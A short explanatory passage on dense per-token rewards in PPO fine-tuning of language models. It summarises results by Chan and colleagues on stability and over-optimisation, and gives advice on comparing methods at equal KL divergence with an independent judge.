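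Real training runs can stop early, settle on a mediocre policy or collapse, so a head start can still affect the result. Chan and colleagues varied the length of generated film reviews from about 25 to 150 tokens. At the longer lengths, ordinary PPO often found a good policy and then lost it, while every dense method stayed stable, including the one that splits the score equally among tokens. They didn't search widely for better ordinary PPO settings, and doing so might have prevented some of the failures.

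If the reward model is flawed, faster training may also lead the policy to exploit its errors sooner. Chan and colleagues saw no additional over-optimisation but say they didn't explore it fully. Most of the reported gains are in the score that the policy was trained to raise, and independent judgments vary more. In dialogue, an automatic judge preferred the attention method's answers to ordinary PPO's 69% of the time, while Nikulkov's judge found no difference.

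A developer who tries dense rewards should include a run that divides the score equally among the tokens, and compare all the policies at the same KL divergence using a judge that played no part in training. If equal shares do just as well, the method's estimates of which tokens mattered aren't helping.
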